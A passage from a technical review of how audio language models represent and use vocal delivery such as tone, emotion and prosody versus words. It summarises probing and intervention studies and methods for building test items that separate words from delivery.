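The results for Chroma are harder to interpret. Koduru and colleagues conclude that style disappears before it reaches Chroma's language model, and that later layers partly reconstruct it from context. They did not probe the 36 layers in between because CKA there was close to 1, but their result for Whisper shows that CKA can be close to 1 even when style is present. Context can't explain the recovery to 79.9%, since the words are the same in every style. Some information from the voice must have reached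 the language model in a form that the first-layer probe missed.

The researchers asked the models themselves to describe the tone briefly, then sorted the replies by keyword. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9% of the whispers and 85.1% of the laughing clips, while Qwen2-Audio recognised 1.2% and 17.4%. Some of the scoring is doubtful. Qwen2.5-Omni lost credit for describing a sad voice as "sleepy", a reasonable word for slow, quiet speech. The keyword list also has no category for enunciated speech, so "neutral" presumably counted as right for both that style and the default one. If so, a program that always answered "neutral" would score 28.6%, higher than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma.

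The researchers then measured whether the answers depended more on the sentence or on the style. Let N(t, x) be the normalised mutual information between the tone t that a model names and the sentence x, and N(t, e) the same for the speaking style e. The leakage ratio is

L = N(t, x) / [N(t, x) + N(t, e)],

so values near 1 mean that the answers follow the words. It was 0.977 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.844 for Chroma and 0.272 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The dataset has far more sentences than styles, which inflates the ratio. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters to match the seven styles, the ratios fell to 0.787, 0.318 and 0.020. The order is the same, but Chroma's answers now follow the voice more than the words, so the paper's description of Chroma as "content driven" depends on how one counts. The clusters may err in the other direction, because sentences with similar vocabulary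 can express different emotions.

The most informative comparison is between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. Style was easier to recover from Qwen2-Audio's last layer, yet Qwen2.5-Omni named the style correctly nearly three times as often. Koduru and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-Omni being trained to generate speech. They may be right, but the two models also differ in their projectors and other training, and Chroma generates speech too.

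An attempted repair supports the same conclusion. The researchers retrained only Qwen2-Audio's projector, to make its output more informative about style and less informative about content. A classifier could then identify the style from the projector's output with 93.3% accuracy, but Qwen2-Audio's own accuracy fell from 19.7% to 18.0%. The researchers conclude that a linear projector cannot separate style from content. A simpler explanation is that the language model, which they left unchanged, had never learned to use style, so a clearer signal did not help.

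### Detail that the last encoder layer lacks

Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, found more loss in the encoder. They built VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about synthetic speech in which the words make a false claim about the voice. An adult might claim to be a child, or a speaker whose pitch falls might say "I am currently speaking with a rising tone." The ten tasks, with 200 questions each, cover age, gender, emotion, intonation, speaker identity, the number of speakers, and changes in pitch, volume, speed and vocal range.

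Twelve models answered correctly 15.3% of the time on average and chose the false claim 64.3% of the time. Guessing would be correct about 27.5% of the time, since the gender questions have two options and the others have four. GPT-4o Audio answered 8.6% correctly and chose the false claim on 81.6%. Qwen2.5-Omni's answers had followed speaking style in *Heard but Not Heeded*, but it scored only 7.95% here, so how far it follows the voice depends heavily on the test.

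Pang and colleagues also played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves properties such as volume and timbre. GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose to 43.9%, and Audio Flamingo 3's rose from 17.4% to 38.8%. The words had prevented the models from using some of the vocal cues they could detect. But these scores are not far above guessing, so the models were also poor at judging voices.

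The researchers then probed Audio Flamingo 3 from the encoder to the end of the language model. Probes for pitch, volume, speed and vocal range were more accurate in early or middle encoder layers than in the last one, whose output the projector normally receives, so the encoder loses some of this detail. Accuracy often dropped again at the projector. Probes for speaker identity became more accurate through the language model, but the model's own answers remained poor, so the language model does not use some of the information it receives.

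Whispering and laughter change a voice drastically, which may explain why the probes in *Heard but Not Heeded* showed less loss of tone in the encoder. The encoder's training also matters. Audio Flamingo 2's encoder, CLAP, learned to match sounds with written descriptions instead of transcribing speech, and it kept acoustic detail in its deeper layers.

Probe accuracy on VoxParadox may partly reflect information about the words. In the gender task, the spoken claim is always the wrong one of two answers, so a probe could score 100% by detecting the claim and choosing the other answer. In tasks with four options, the claim rules out one. This flaw probably doesn't account for the main result, because Pang and colleagues found similar patterns in VoxCeleb2, a collection of natural speech where reversing a claim would not work.

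### Giving the language model earlier encoder layers

To recover the lost detail, Pang and colleagues gave the language model a mixture of five encoder layers. If H⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l and P⁽ˡ⁾ is a projector for that layer, the language model receives

Z = Σ αₗ P⁽ˡ⁾(H⁽ˡ⁾).

A small network sets the weights αₗ, which add up to 1, from the text of the question, so a question about pitch can draw more on middle layers than a question about meaning does. The researchers fine-tuned the language model with this mixer in place, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows percent accuracy on VoxParadox, which they did not use for training.

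| Training | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.40 | 14.85 |
| Fine-tuning, last encoder layer only | 34.80 | 45.70 |
| Fine-tuning with the mixer | 60.00 | 68.65 |
| Mixer and preference training | 65.20 | 72.30 |

With the full treatment, the share of answers that followed the false claim fell from 68.5% to 22.6% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 70.3% to 16.0% for Qwen2-Audio. On another benchmark, MMSU, their accuracy on questions about voices rose by 17 and 29 points, respectively.

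The intermediate steps show that both kinds of loss matter. Fine-tuning alone improved accuracy considerably, so the last encoder layer contained information that the language model was not using. The mixer then added more than 20 points. But when the researchers gave Audio Flamingo 3 two extra encoder layers without retraining its language model, accuracy rose only from 17.4% to 19.75%.

The gains were also uneven. After the full treatment, Qwen2-Audio answered every pitch question correctly but scored 27.5% on questions about the intonation of a whole sentence, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Intonation distinguishes a question from a statement and often marks sarcasm, so it matters more in conversation than knowing which of three clips had the highest pitch.

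### Early, middle and late layers of the language model

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, examined which layers of the language model contain information about the speaker's voice. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, whose language models both have 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Probes for age, gender and emotion did well in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and ended near chance. Probes for what the speaker wanted, such as turning a light on or off, showed almost the opposite pattern, improving sharply at layer 7 and declining from layer 15. The researchers conclude that layers 0 to 6 represent the voice, layers 7 to 14 process the meaning, and layers 15 to 27 prepare the reply.

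They then retrained different ranges of layers on 9,000 synthetic clips. Each sentence was spoken in contrasting voices, and each voice had a different reply. For example, a child and an adult might both ask how to fix a lamp, and the reply to the child should suggest getting an adult's help. GPT-4.1 scored each model's replies, giving 1 if a reply suited the speaker, 0 if it was general and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. The table shows the average scores.

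| Layers retrained | Qwen2.5-Omni, age | Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | Kimi-Audio, age | Kimi-Audio, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.018 |
| 0–6 | 0.925 | 0.348 | 0.920 | 0.460 |
| 7–14 | 0.930 | 0.368 | 0.700 | 0.310 |
| 15–27 | 0.745 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 0–14 | 0.960 | 0.460 | 0.915 | 0.623 |
| 0–27 | 0.915 | 0.393 | 0.890 | 0.623 |

Retraining the late layers did not improve the emotion scores, and retraining layers 0 to 14 worked at least as well as retraining all 28. This fits the idea that the models lose information about emotion before the late layers. In the final version, the researchers also trained layer 14 to predict the speaker's age, gender or emotion, which raised the emotion scores slightly, to 0.503 and 0.625. General helpfulness fell by about one point out of 100.

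The probes found little information about age near the end of Qwen2.5-Omni, but the score still rose to 0.745 when only layers 15 to 27 changed, so information about age must have reached those layers. *Heard but Not Heeded* also recovered speaking style from the last layer of the same model with 73.6% accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained their probes on only 100 clips per category, so the probes may have missed some information.

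The retraining changed replies that matter for safety. The researchers wrote 70 requests that are harmless from an adult but risky from a child, such as how to make a bonfire. When the requests came in a child's voice, Qwen2.5-Omni responded suitably to five before retraining and 68 afterwards, while Kimi-Audio went from three to 69. None of these requests was in the training data, but the test appears to have used the same 11 synthetic child voices as the training, so the models may partly have learned to recognise particular voices. When the researchers used new voices to test replies that depend on the speaker's gender, Kimi-Audio's success rate fell from 96.5% to 68.5%, although Qwen2.5-Omni's fell only to 92.0%.

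Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, found a similar benefit from retraining early layers. They retrained layers 2 to 11 of Qwen2.5-Omni, where several of their probes lost accuracy. The model's score on questions about details within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, rose by 44 points, from 34.0% to 78.4%. It rose by 19 points when they retrained layers 18 to 27 instead. Across 11 tasks that they also probed, the model's answers improved by 27 points on average, while probes on its last layer improved by only 11. The model had apparently learned to make better use of information it already had.

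### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe can recover information that the rest of the model does not use. Suppose a layer represents an utterance by two numbers, h = (c, v), where c is 1 for reassuring words and −1 for a request for help, and v is 1 for a calm voice and −1 for a crying one. If the next step escalates the call exactly when c is −1, a probe can still identify the voice perfectly from v, but changing v never changes the decision.

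Suppose the decision depends on a weighted sum u·h of the activations h, and replacing a calm voice with a crying one changes the activations by δ. The sum then changes by u·δ, which is zero if δ is orthogonal to u, however large δ is. A probe learns its own weights, so it can still detect the change in voice.

Probes also get help that the model doesn't. Researchers train them on the correct labels, and Peng and colleagues also gave some of theirs the location of the relevant part of the recording. In one case, a probe on the last layer identified the prolonged word 96.2% of the time, while the model answered correctly 37.1% of the time. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, such a gap doesn't by itself prove that the model leaves available information unused.

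Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to get more out of probes in text models. The idea is to train one probe for the task and another for the shortcut, then check whether they point in similar directions. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, the entanglement is

|w₁·w₂| / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖),

which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. High entanglement should mean that the shortcut affects the model's decisions, and low entanglement that the cue is present but harmless.

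Singh tested this on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In one experiment, the models learned to tell positive from negative text. Nearly all the negative training examples were in capitals, and nearly all the positive ones were in lower case. When 99% of the examples followed this pattern, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the shortcut. In a second experiment, the cue was a label, "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", in front of the text. In a third, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the cue was the overlap in words between them.

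With a larger training set, final entanglement for capitals was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. For the speaker label it was below 0.01 in both models, although probes could detect the label almost perfectly. Penalising entanglement during training raised accuracy on text without the shortcut by 10 points for both capitals and word overlap, but made no real difference for the speaker label.

These results need replication. All four gains, for two models and two tasks, were exactly 10.0 points, which is an unlikely coincidence. The paper also presents some curves as repeated runs with different random seeds, but its figures label them "illustrative". The speaker-label shortcut was harmful despite its low entanglement. Llama did 14.0 points worse when the label was missing, almost as large a drop as the 15.0 points for word overlap.

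### Changing the activations that carry tone

Researchers can test whether a model uses information about tone by changing that information inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. They can swap the activations from one recording into another, remove the parts that respond to tone, or steer the model by adding a direction associated with a tone. Few studies have done this for tone in speech models, and most of them date from 2026.

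Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, swapped and steered activations in four models that had to tell questions from statements, or one emotion from another, in recordings with matched words. They first measured how much the models used the voice by comparing answers to the recording, to the transcript alone, and to a transcript that stated the tone. On questions and statements, the recording improved three models' results over the transcript alone by only 30% to 36% as much as the stated tone did. The fourth, DeSTA2.5, called every clip a statement, although a probe could separate the two perfectly.

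The researchers then chose the layer where tone was easiest to read through the model's own output vocabulary. For steering, they computed d, the difference between the average activations for two tones, such as angry and neutral, and replaced the activation h at the position where the answer begins with

h + αd.

The intervention moved the answer toward the intended tone in all 18 combinations of model and task. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips that the model called angry rose from 36.6% to 100% with α set to 2. Swapping in the activation from a recording with the opposite tone also had the expected effect.

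These effects are causal, but they are weaker evidence about tone than they seem. Peng and Nuchged point out that steering also changed the models' answers for some neutral clips to "angry", so it biased the models toward one answer rather than simply correcting their mistakes. The interventions also came late in the network. On one emotion dataset, the chosen layer in DeSTA2.5 was the last of 32, where the activation already determines the answer, so swapping it amounts to replacing one clip's answer with another's. Intervening in an earlier layer, at the positions that hold the audio, would give better evidence that the model uses the tone itself.

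In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) looked for individual units that were unusually active for one emotion, then switched off the most selective 0.5% in three models. With the two best selection methods, accuracy on that emotion fell by 12 to 15 points, while accuracy on the others changed by two points or less on average. Switching off the same number of random units had almost no effect. Amplifying the selected units raised accuracy on their emotion by two to three points.

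The models therefore rely on these units to name emotions. But the test recordings came from conversations and podcasts, in which people often express emotion in their words as well as their tone. A unit that responds to anger could be responding to either. Repeating the experiment with neutral sentences spoken in angry voices would show whether the units respond to tone.

Making a model follow the voice might also require reducing the text's influence rather than strengthening the audio signal. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-Audio recordings paired with written text that contradicted them, such as a claim that a female speaker was male. A probe recovered the speaker's gender perfectly from what the language model received. Multiplying the audio activations by up to five did not make the model follow the voice, and at a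 factor of five its accuracy on control items fell from 100% to 10%.

Cutting the link between the written claim and the position where the answer begins had no effect either, because the model had already copied the claim into the words in between. Banerjee and colleagues then stopped every newly generated word from drawing on the claim in the middle layers. The share of free-form descriptions that repeated the false claim fell from 100% to 37.5% for emotion and 43.3% for gender, and about half of the descriptions now named the emotion or gender in the voice. Accuracy rose on items where the text and the voice agreed, so the intervention had not just damaged the model. The experiment covers one model and few items, and the misleading words were in the prompt, not in the speech.

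*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, by Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), used similar methods to find where models combine sound with text in general audio comprehension. In the studies of tone, the models only had to name or describe what was in the voice, and none of these studies changed the activations during a conversation to see whether the system would make a different decision. A direct test would swap the activations produced by a calm caller and a crying one who say the same words, and record whether the system still ends the call.

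## How to build test items that separate words from delivery

Measuring the effects of words and delivery separately requires recordings in which one changes and the other stays the same. These are hard to make because a single sound wave carries both, and most ways of changing one also change the other slightly.

Actors and speech synthesisers can produce one sentence in two deliveries. Audio software can instead take an existing recording and remove most of the delivery or most of the words. Each method has side effects:

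| Method | What it changes or removes | What leaks through | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors read one script in two styles | The delivery | Unplanned differences in speed, pauses and emphasis | Exaggerated, conventional emotion |
| A synthesiser reads one script in two styles | The delivery | Differences in speed and length | Weak emotion, or the quirks of one synthesiser |
| Flattening pitch and loudness | Most intonation and stress | Rhythm, pauses and voice quality | A robotic sound and loud breaths |
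| Low-pass filtering at about 300 Hz | Most of the sound that distinguishes words | Some of the words | A muffled sound, with little voice quality left |
| Replacing the spectral envelope | The changing resonances that distinguish vowels and many consonants | Timing and the pattern of voiced sounds | An artificial voice |

### Producing one sentence in two deliveries

Actors supply human voices, but they tend to perform emotions in a conventional way. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) notes that such recordings may not reflect how people perceive emotion in natural speech. It instead builds emotional speech from listeners' judgements, by varying properties such as average pitch and pitch slope. The resulting sad speech was slow with a narrow pitch range, and the angry speech was fast with a low average pitch and a wide range. This method needs no acting, but it varies only the properties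 the researchers chose, which did not include the spectral features that help make a voice sound tense or breathy.

A synthesiser gives the experimenter more control, since one voice can read a script in both styles. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* used software to confirm that the speaker stayed the same, but the frustrated recordings still tended to be faster. People express emotion partly through speed, so making both recordings the same length would remove some of the delivery under test. It is better to keep the difference and check whether length alone could explain the results.

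### Flattening pitch and loudness

Software can hold the pitch and loudness of a recording at their averages, which leaves the speech intelligible but robotic. The rhythm and pauses remain, so a system can still pick up some of the delivery. In Mandarin, where pitch distinguishes one word from another, flattening the pitch completely would also damage the content.

Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) used flattening in *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?* to study models that predict who will speak next in a conversation. Prosody can matter for this because "Did you drive here?" and "Did you drive here this morning?" begin with the same four words, and a listener can tell only from the delivery whether the speaker is about to stop after "here".

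They also included a sham alteration, which shifted a speaker's whole pitch contour but kept its rises and falls. In theory this should not affect the predictions, so any effect points to the processing itself. The sham worsened performance less than the other alterations did, but it still had an effect, especially on the model that made 100 predictions per second. Flattening the loudness made that model perform worse than always predicting the more common outcome. However, flattening also made breaths very loud, and there was no sham version for loudness, so the drop may have come from the missing loudness cues or from the loud breaths.

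### Filtering out the words

The low-pass filter in the sarcasm experiment hid the words by removing all sound above 300 Hz. This works because the pitch of most adult voices is below that frequency, while most of the sound that distinguishes vowels and consonants is higher.

Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025), in *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, used this filter to test whether a system can answer questions from prosody alone. The system received a spoken question and a passage from a Wikipedia article read aloud, and had to mark the part of the passage containing the answer. Chi and colleagues trained separate systems on natural speech, speech with flattened pitch and loudness, and filtered speech, then tested each system on all three.

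If P is the share of the marked stretch that belongs to the answer, and R is the share of the answer that the marked stretch covers, the score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table shows F1 as a percentage, on questions that the passage clearly answers.

| Training speech | Tested on natural speech | Tested on flattened speech | Tested on filtered speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 36.0 | 30.0 | 10.6 |
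| Flattened | 29.3 | 33.4 | 8.2 |
| Filtered | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.3 |

The system trained and tested on filtered speech scored 18.3, about three times the score of 6.0 that white noise produced. Chi and colleagues conclude that prosody alone can guide a system to some of the answers. But the filter did not remove all the words, because a speech recogniser trained on speech with the same filter still recovered roughly half of them on these recordings, with a word error rate of 44.5%.

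A further test suggests that the system used these leftover traces of words. When Chi and colleagues paired each passage with a random question, the score on filtered speech fell from 18.3 to 9.8. A system that relied only on emphasis in the passage would not have needed the right question. The melody of a question rarely reveals its subject, so the system was probably matching traces of words in the question to similar traces in the passage.

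Leftover words probably don't explain the whole score, though. On the full test set, raising the cut-off from 200 to 400 Hz lowered the recogniser's error rate from 80.3% to 49.2%, but the question-answering score hardly changed. The score with random questions was also higher than the score for white noise (9.8 versus 6.0), which fits the idea that speakers stress the parts of a passage most likely to contain an answer.

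The study also concludes that systems rely mainly on words when words are available. The system trained on natural speech lost 6.0 points when tested on flattened speech and 25.4 on filtered speech. Some of each loss comes from the unfamiliar sound. A system trained and tested on flattened speech scored only 2.6 points lower than the one trained and tested on natural speech, so variation in pitch and loudness added little to performance on this task.

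### Checking for leftover words

A recogniser trained only on ordinary speech can make a filter look more effective than it is. Porteš and Horák (2026), in *Prosody-to-Text*, filtered 750,000 clips at about 450 Hz and trained a version of Whisper on them. Its word error rate was 36.7% on similar recordings from YouTube and 60.0% on speech from an animated series. A larger version of Whisper without this training had an error rate of 100.1% on the same YouTube recordings. (The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.)

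At an error rate of 60%, the trained model turned "Surely a warrior can handle a fall from this height" into "Clearly a lawyer can handle a search in much longer." The original meaning is gone, but a system that searches for the keyword "handle" would still find a match.

Porteš and Horák then generated artificial sound from only the pitch and loudness of the recordings. After further training, the error rate on the YouTube clips was 68.9%. A language model can predict some words from common phrases, which accounts for some of the correct output. Still, the result suggests that prosody carries information about the words. If so, no filter can completely separate the two.

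In their experiment on pitch and pauses in sarcasm, Chen and colleagues tested the 300 Hz filter with an ordinary speech recogniser, which could not make out the words. This is reasonable evidence that the Qwen models could not make them out either, since they were presumably trained on little filtered speech. This check would not be enough for a system trained on filtered recordings.

Filtering also removes part of the delivery. *Evaluation of delexicalization methods for research on emotional speech* (Audibert, Carbone and colleagues, 2023) points out that most methods of removing words also lose spectral cues that are crucial for recognising emotion, and proposes a method based on voice morphing to keep some of them. A system that misses anger in a filtered recording may therefore still recognise it in the full voice.

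### Four versions of every clip

The spectral envelope describes how a sound's energy is spread over high and low frequencies. It changes as the speaker's mouth moves, and vowels differ mainly in their envelopes. Software can replace the changing envelope with a fixed one while keeping the original pitch. This makes the words hard to recognise but preserves their timing and the alternation between voiced sounds like "z" and unvoiced ones like "s". In many programs the envelope also carries loudness, so fixing the envelope can flatten the loudness unless the experimenter restores the original loudness pattern.

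Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, combined this method with flattening to test how systems detect sarcasm. They prepared four versions of each clip:

| Version | Processing | What it mainly keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original (O) | None | Words and delivery |
| Lexical-preserving (L) | Flattened pitch and loudness | Words and timing |
| Prosody-preserving (P) | Fixed spectral envelope | Pitch and timing |
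| Neutralised (F) | Both | Timing |

For Mandarin, they halved the variation in pitch instead of removing it, so that the tones that distinguish words would keep their shape.

The clips came from two collections: MUStARD, with 690 clips from English-language television, and CMMA, with 3,960 from Mandarin conversations. Half of the MUStARD clips were sarcastic, compared with 11.4% of the CMMA clips. The main model was Qwen3-Omni, which had to answer yes or no to whether the speaker was sarcastic. Sun and colleagues turned the probabilities of the two answers into a score,

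s = log[p(yes) / p(no)],

which is positive when the model favours "yes".

They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well these scores separated sarcastic from sincere clips. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sarcastic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen sincere one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the sincere clips tend to score higher.

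| Collection | O | L | P | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMA | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.549 | 0.471 |
| MUStARD | 0.775 | 0.669 | 0.370 | 0.343 |

If A is the AUROC for a given version, the value of keeping the words or the prosody, compared with keeping neither, is

Δ_L = A_L − A_F

Δ_P = A_P − A_F.

On MUStARD, Δ_L is 0.326 and Δ_P is 0.027. The difference, A_L − A_P, is 0.299 in favour of the words. On CMMA, the same difference is 0.139.

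The interaction shows whether the original pitch and loudness help more when the words are intelligible:

I = (A_O − A_L) − (A_P − A_F).

On MUStARD, restoring the delivery raised the AUROC by 0.106 when the model could make out the words and by 0.027 when it could not. The difference between these gains, 0.079, is the interaction. A positive interaction would be expected if sarcasm depends on a clash between words and voice, but Sun and colleagues caution that an interaction does not identify the mechanism. On CMMA, the interaction was slightly negative, at −0.032.

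### How clip length distorted the result

The neutralised MUStARD clips had almost no intelligible words and little intonation, so the model's AUROC should have been near 0.5. It was 0.343, so the model systematically gave sincere clips higher scores than sarcastic ones, probably because the sincere clips were shorter. They lasted 4.45 seconds on average, and the sarcastic clips lasted 5.77 seconds. Ranking the clips by duration alone, with the longest as the most likely to be sarcastic, gave an AUROC of 0.660.

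Qwen3-Omni's scores for unintelligible speech instead fell as clips got longer (rank correlation of −0.72). A program that rated shorter clips as more sarcastic would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.660 = 0.340, almost the same as the model's 0.343.

Sun and colleagues corrected for this by sorting the clips into five groups by length. Within each group, they gave every clip the weight

w = (number of clips in the smaller class) / (number of clips in this clip's class).

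Suppose one group of clips of similar length has 30 sarcastic and 10 sincere clips. Each sarcastic clip gets a weight of 1/3 and each sincere clip a weight of 1, so both classes count as 10. When every group is weighted this way, a clip's length group no longer predicts whether it is sarcastic, although small differences in length remain within each group.

After this correction, the AUROC for the neutralised MUStARD clips rose from 0.343 to 0.447, and the advantage of words over prosody fell from 0.299 to 0.135. More than half of the original advantage was therefore due to clip length. Longer clips had lowered the scores for prosody-preserving speech to below chance, which made the words look more valuable by comparison. The remaining advantage is still clear (95% confidence interval 0.094 to 0.210). On CMMA, the correction changed little, raising the advantage from 0.139 to 0.148.

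The speaker or conversation can be a hidden cue too, for example if one sitcom character makes most of the sarcastic remarks. On CMMA, the original delivery improved the AUROC by 0.046 over flattened speech, but by only 0.006 when Sun and colleagues compared clips within the same conversation. On MUStARD, the improvement fell only from 0.106 to 0.090 when they compared clips from the same speaker. The delivery seems to have helped with the English clips in MUStARD but hardly at all with the Mandarin ones in CMMA.

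Flattening also distorted the words somewhat, raising a speech recogniser's error rate by 11.0 points on MUStARD and 19.9 on CMMA. To check whether this affected the result, Sun and colleagues had a synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice. This speech was easier to recognise than the originals. Words still had an advantage over prosody, of 0.173 on MUStARD and 0.157 on CMMA after correcting for length, so the result does not depend on a single method of preserving the words.

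### Why a score can move without changing the answer

The original pitch did affect Qwen3-Omni. Its score was higher for the prosody-preserving version than for the neutralised one in 82.5% of MUStARD clips and 74.8% of CMMA clips. But it answered "no" to every clip in both versions. The size of the change also hardly distinguished sarcastic clips from sincere ones, with an AUROC of 0.524 on MUStARD and 0.566 on CMMA.

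For example, suppose the model gives a sincere clip a score of −6 and a sarcastic one −5, and adding the original pitch raises both by 1. For the sarcastic clip, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.7% to 1.8%. The model still answers "no" to both clips because both scores are below zero. The sarcastic clip still ranks above the sincere one, so the AUROC doesn't change. The model is sensitive to pitch, but this doesn't help it detect sarcasm.

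A model's answers can also change while its discrimination stays about the same. On CMMA, replacing the flattened recordings with synthetic speech raised the share of "yes" answers from 14.4% to 30.8%, while AUROC barely moved (0.688 to 0.695). The synthetic voice mostly made the model more likely to answer "yes". The effect of the voice would therefore look large in a test that reports only answers and almost absent in one that reports only AUROC.

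### Degrees of disagreement between words and voice

Most tests class an item as either congruent or incongruent, but words and voice can disagree slightly or completely. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, from October 2026, measures the degree of disagreement. It scores the words and the voice of each clip on valence (how pleasant the emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). It averages ratings from an emotion dictionary to score the words and uses a neural network to score the voice.

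If t is the position of the words and a the position of the voice, the distance between them is

d = ‖t − a‖.

The researchers fitted two overlapping bell curves to the distances in each collection, one for congruent clips and one for incongruent clips. The incongruence score is the probability that a clip belongs to the second curve:

p = π₂N₂(d) / [π₁N₁(d) + π₂N₂(d)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the sizes of the two groups and N₁ and N₂ are the curves. The score puts clips in the same order as the plain distance, so the curves mainly help to decide where incongruence begins.

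A line can score high even when its words and voice express the same emotion. In "Everything was so perfect! I just don't understand!", both were closest to sadness, but the line scored 0.81 because they were far apart within that category.

Two people judged 180 acted clips as congruent or incongruent. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The score's rank correlation with their judgements was 0.65. They called 15% to 17% of the low-scoring clips incongruent, and 85% to 92% of those with medium or high scores. The score therefore separates low incongruence from the rest better than it ranks stronger conflicts.

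Each increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied GPT-audio's odds of mislabelling the emotion by 1.25 in acted speech, 1.15 in television dialogue and 1.20 in online monologues. These figures account for other differences between clips, such as length and the correct emotion. But in the monologues, the score predicted errors just as well when the model had only the transcript, with an odds ratio of 1.22. Conflict between voice and words can't cause errors when the model doesn't receive the voice, so some high-scoring monologues must have difficult transcripts.

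The score also depends heavily on the measuring tools. When the researchers replaced both the dictionary and the voice model, the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.05 to 0.20. Having people rate the degree of conflict would be safer, as would recording a series of deliveries from calm to sobbing. A series would also show how strong a vocal cue has to be before the system responds, which matters because most of the models that missed mild frustration detected strong acted anger.

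### Rewriting a written message twice

The usual way to change the tone of a written message is to have a language model rewrite it, for example to make a polite request rude. But the model may also correct spelling, shorten sentences or add detail. If the dialogue system then responds differently, any of these changes could be the cause.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose rewriting the message twice. They study reward models, which score the replies of other language models during training, but the method also works for other systems with a numerical output. Let f be that output, such as the probability that a system escalates a request, and let y be a rude message. Write Re(y, polite) for its polite rewrite. The obvious estimate of the effect of rudeness is

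f(y) − f(Re(y, polite)).

This compares a person's text with a model's text, so the side effects of rewriting fall on one side only. Reber and colleagues instead have the model turn the polite version back into a rude one:

f(Re(Re(y, polite), rude)) − f(Re(y, polite)).

Both messages have now been through the rewriter, so any side effects that occur in both directions cancel out. For messages that start out polite, the procedure runs in reverse. The average over all messages estimates the effect of rudeness.

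Reber and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score depends on a film review starting with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with one. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great", corrected the errors, and scored −5.6. The second began with "It" again, without the errors, and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is therefore that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero, the correct answer. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the number of errors grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

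The method rests on two assumptions:

- The side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.
- The side effects add the same amount to the output whatever the tone.

The first assumption can fail if the rewriter lengthens messages when making them polite and shortens them when making them rude, because the final messages will then differ in length even though both were rewritten. An experimenter should therefore compare the length and facts of the two final messages. The second assumption would fail if a system penalised typing errors only in rude messages.

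When Reber and colleagues compared long and short replies directly, several leading reward models appeared to favour long ones strongly. The estimates were much smaller after the double-rewrite correction, so a large part of the apparent preference came from other differences between long and short replies.

Likewise, if one speech recording in a pair has been through a filter or synthesiser, the other should go through equivalent processing. Ekstedt and Skantze's sham pitch shift served a similar purpose.

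### Training with two cues together and testing them apart

Crossed items can also show which of two cues a model learns when both fit its training data, as location and shape did in the pictures of stars and moons. Suppose a model learns to sort passages into classes X and Y, and every passage in class X is Spanish computer code while every passage in class Y is English prose. Passages with the other two combinations reveal whether it learned the language or the code:

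| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, class X | Test |
| Prose | Test | Training, class Y |

If the model puts Spanish prose in class X and English code in class Y, it learned to classify by language, not by whether the text is prose or code. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, did this when researchers ran the experiment. They then repeated it with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including emotional wording, formality, capital letters and false statements.

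For features A and B, they measured D(A,B), the average log-odds with which the model followed A instead of B on the two test combinations. They found that they could give each feature a single strength, s, so that

D(A,B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one will win. Strengths estimated without a particular pair still predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, and false statements were among the weakest. When emotional wording and truthfulness would have sorted the passages differently, the model sorted them by emotion.

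Which feature a model learns can depend on how the training data pairs them. The model learned mood when trained on confident, happy passages against hesitant, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. An experimenter should therefore train one model on each pairing before concluding that one feature is the stronger cue. Language models wrote most of the passages, which may have made some features more obvious than they are in ordinary text.

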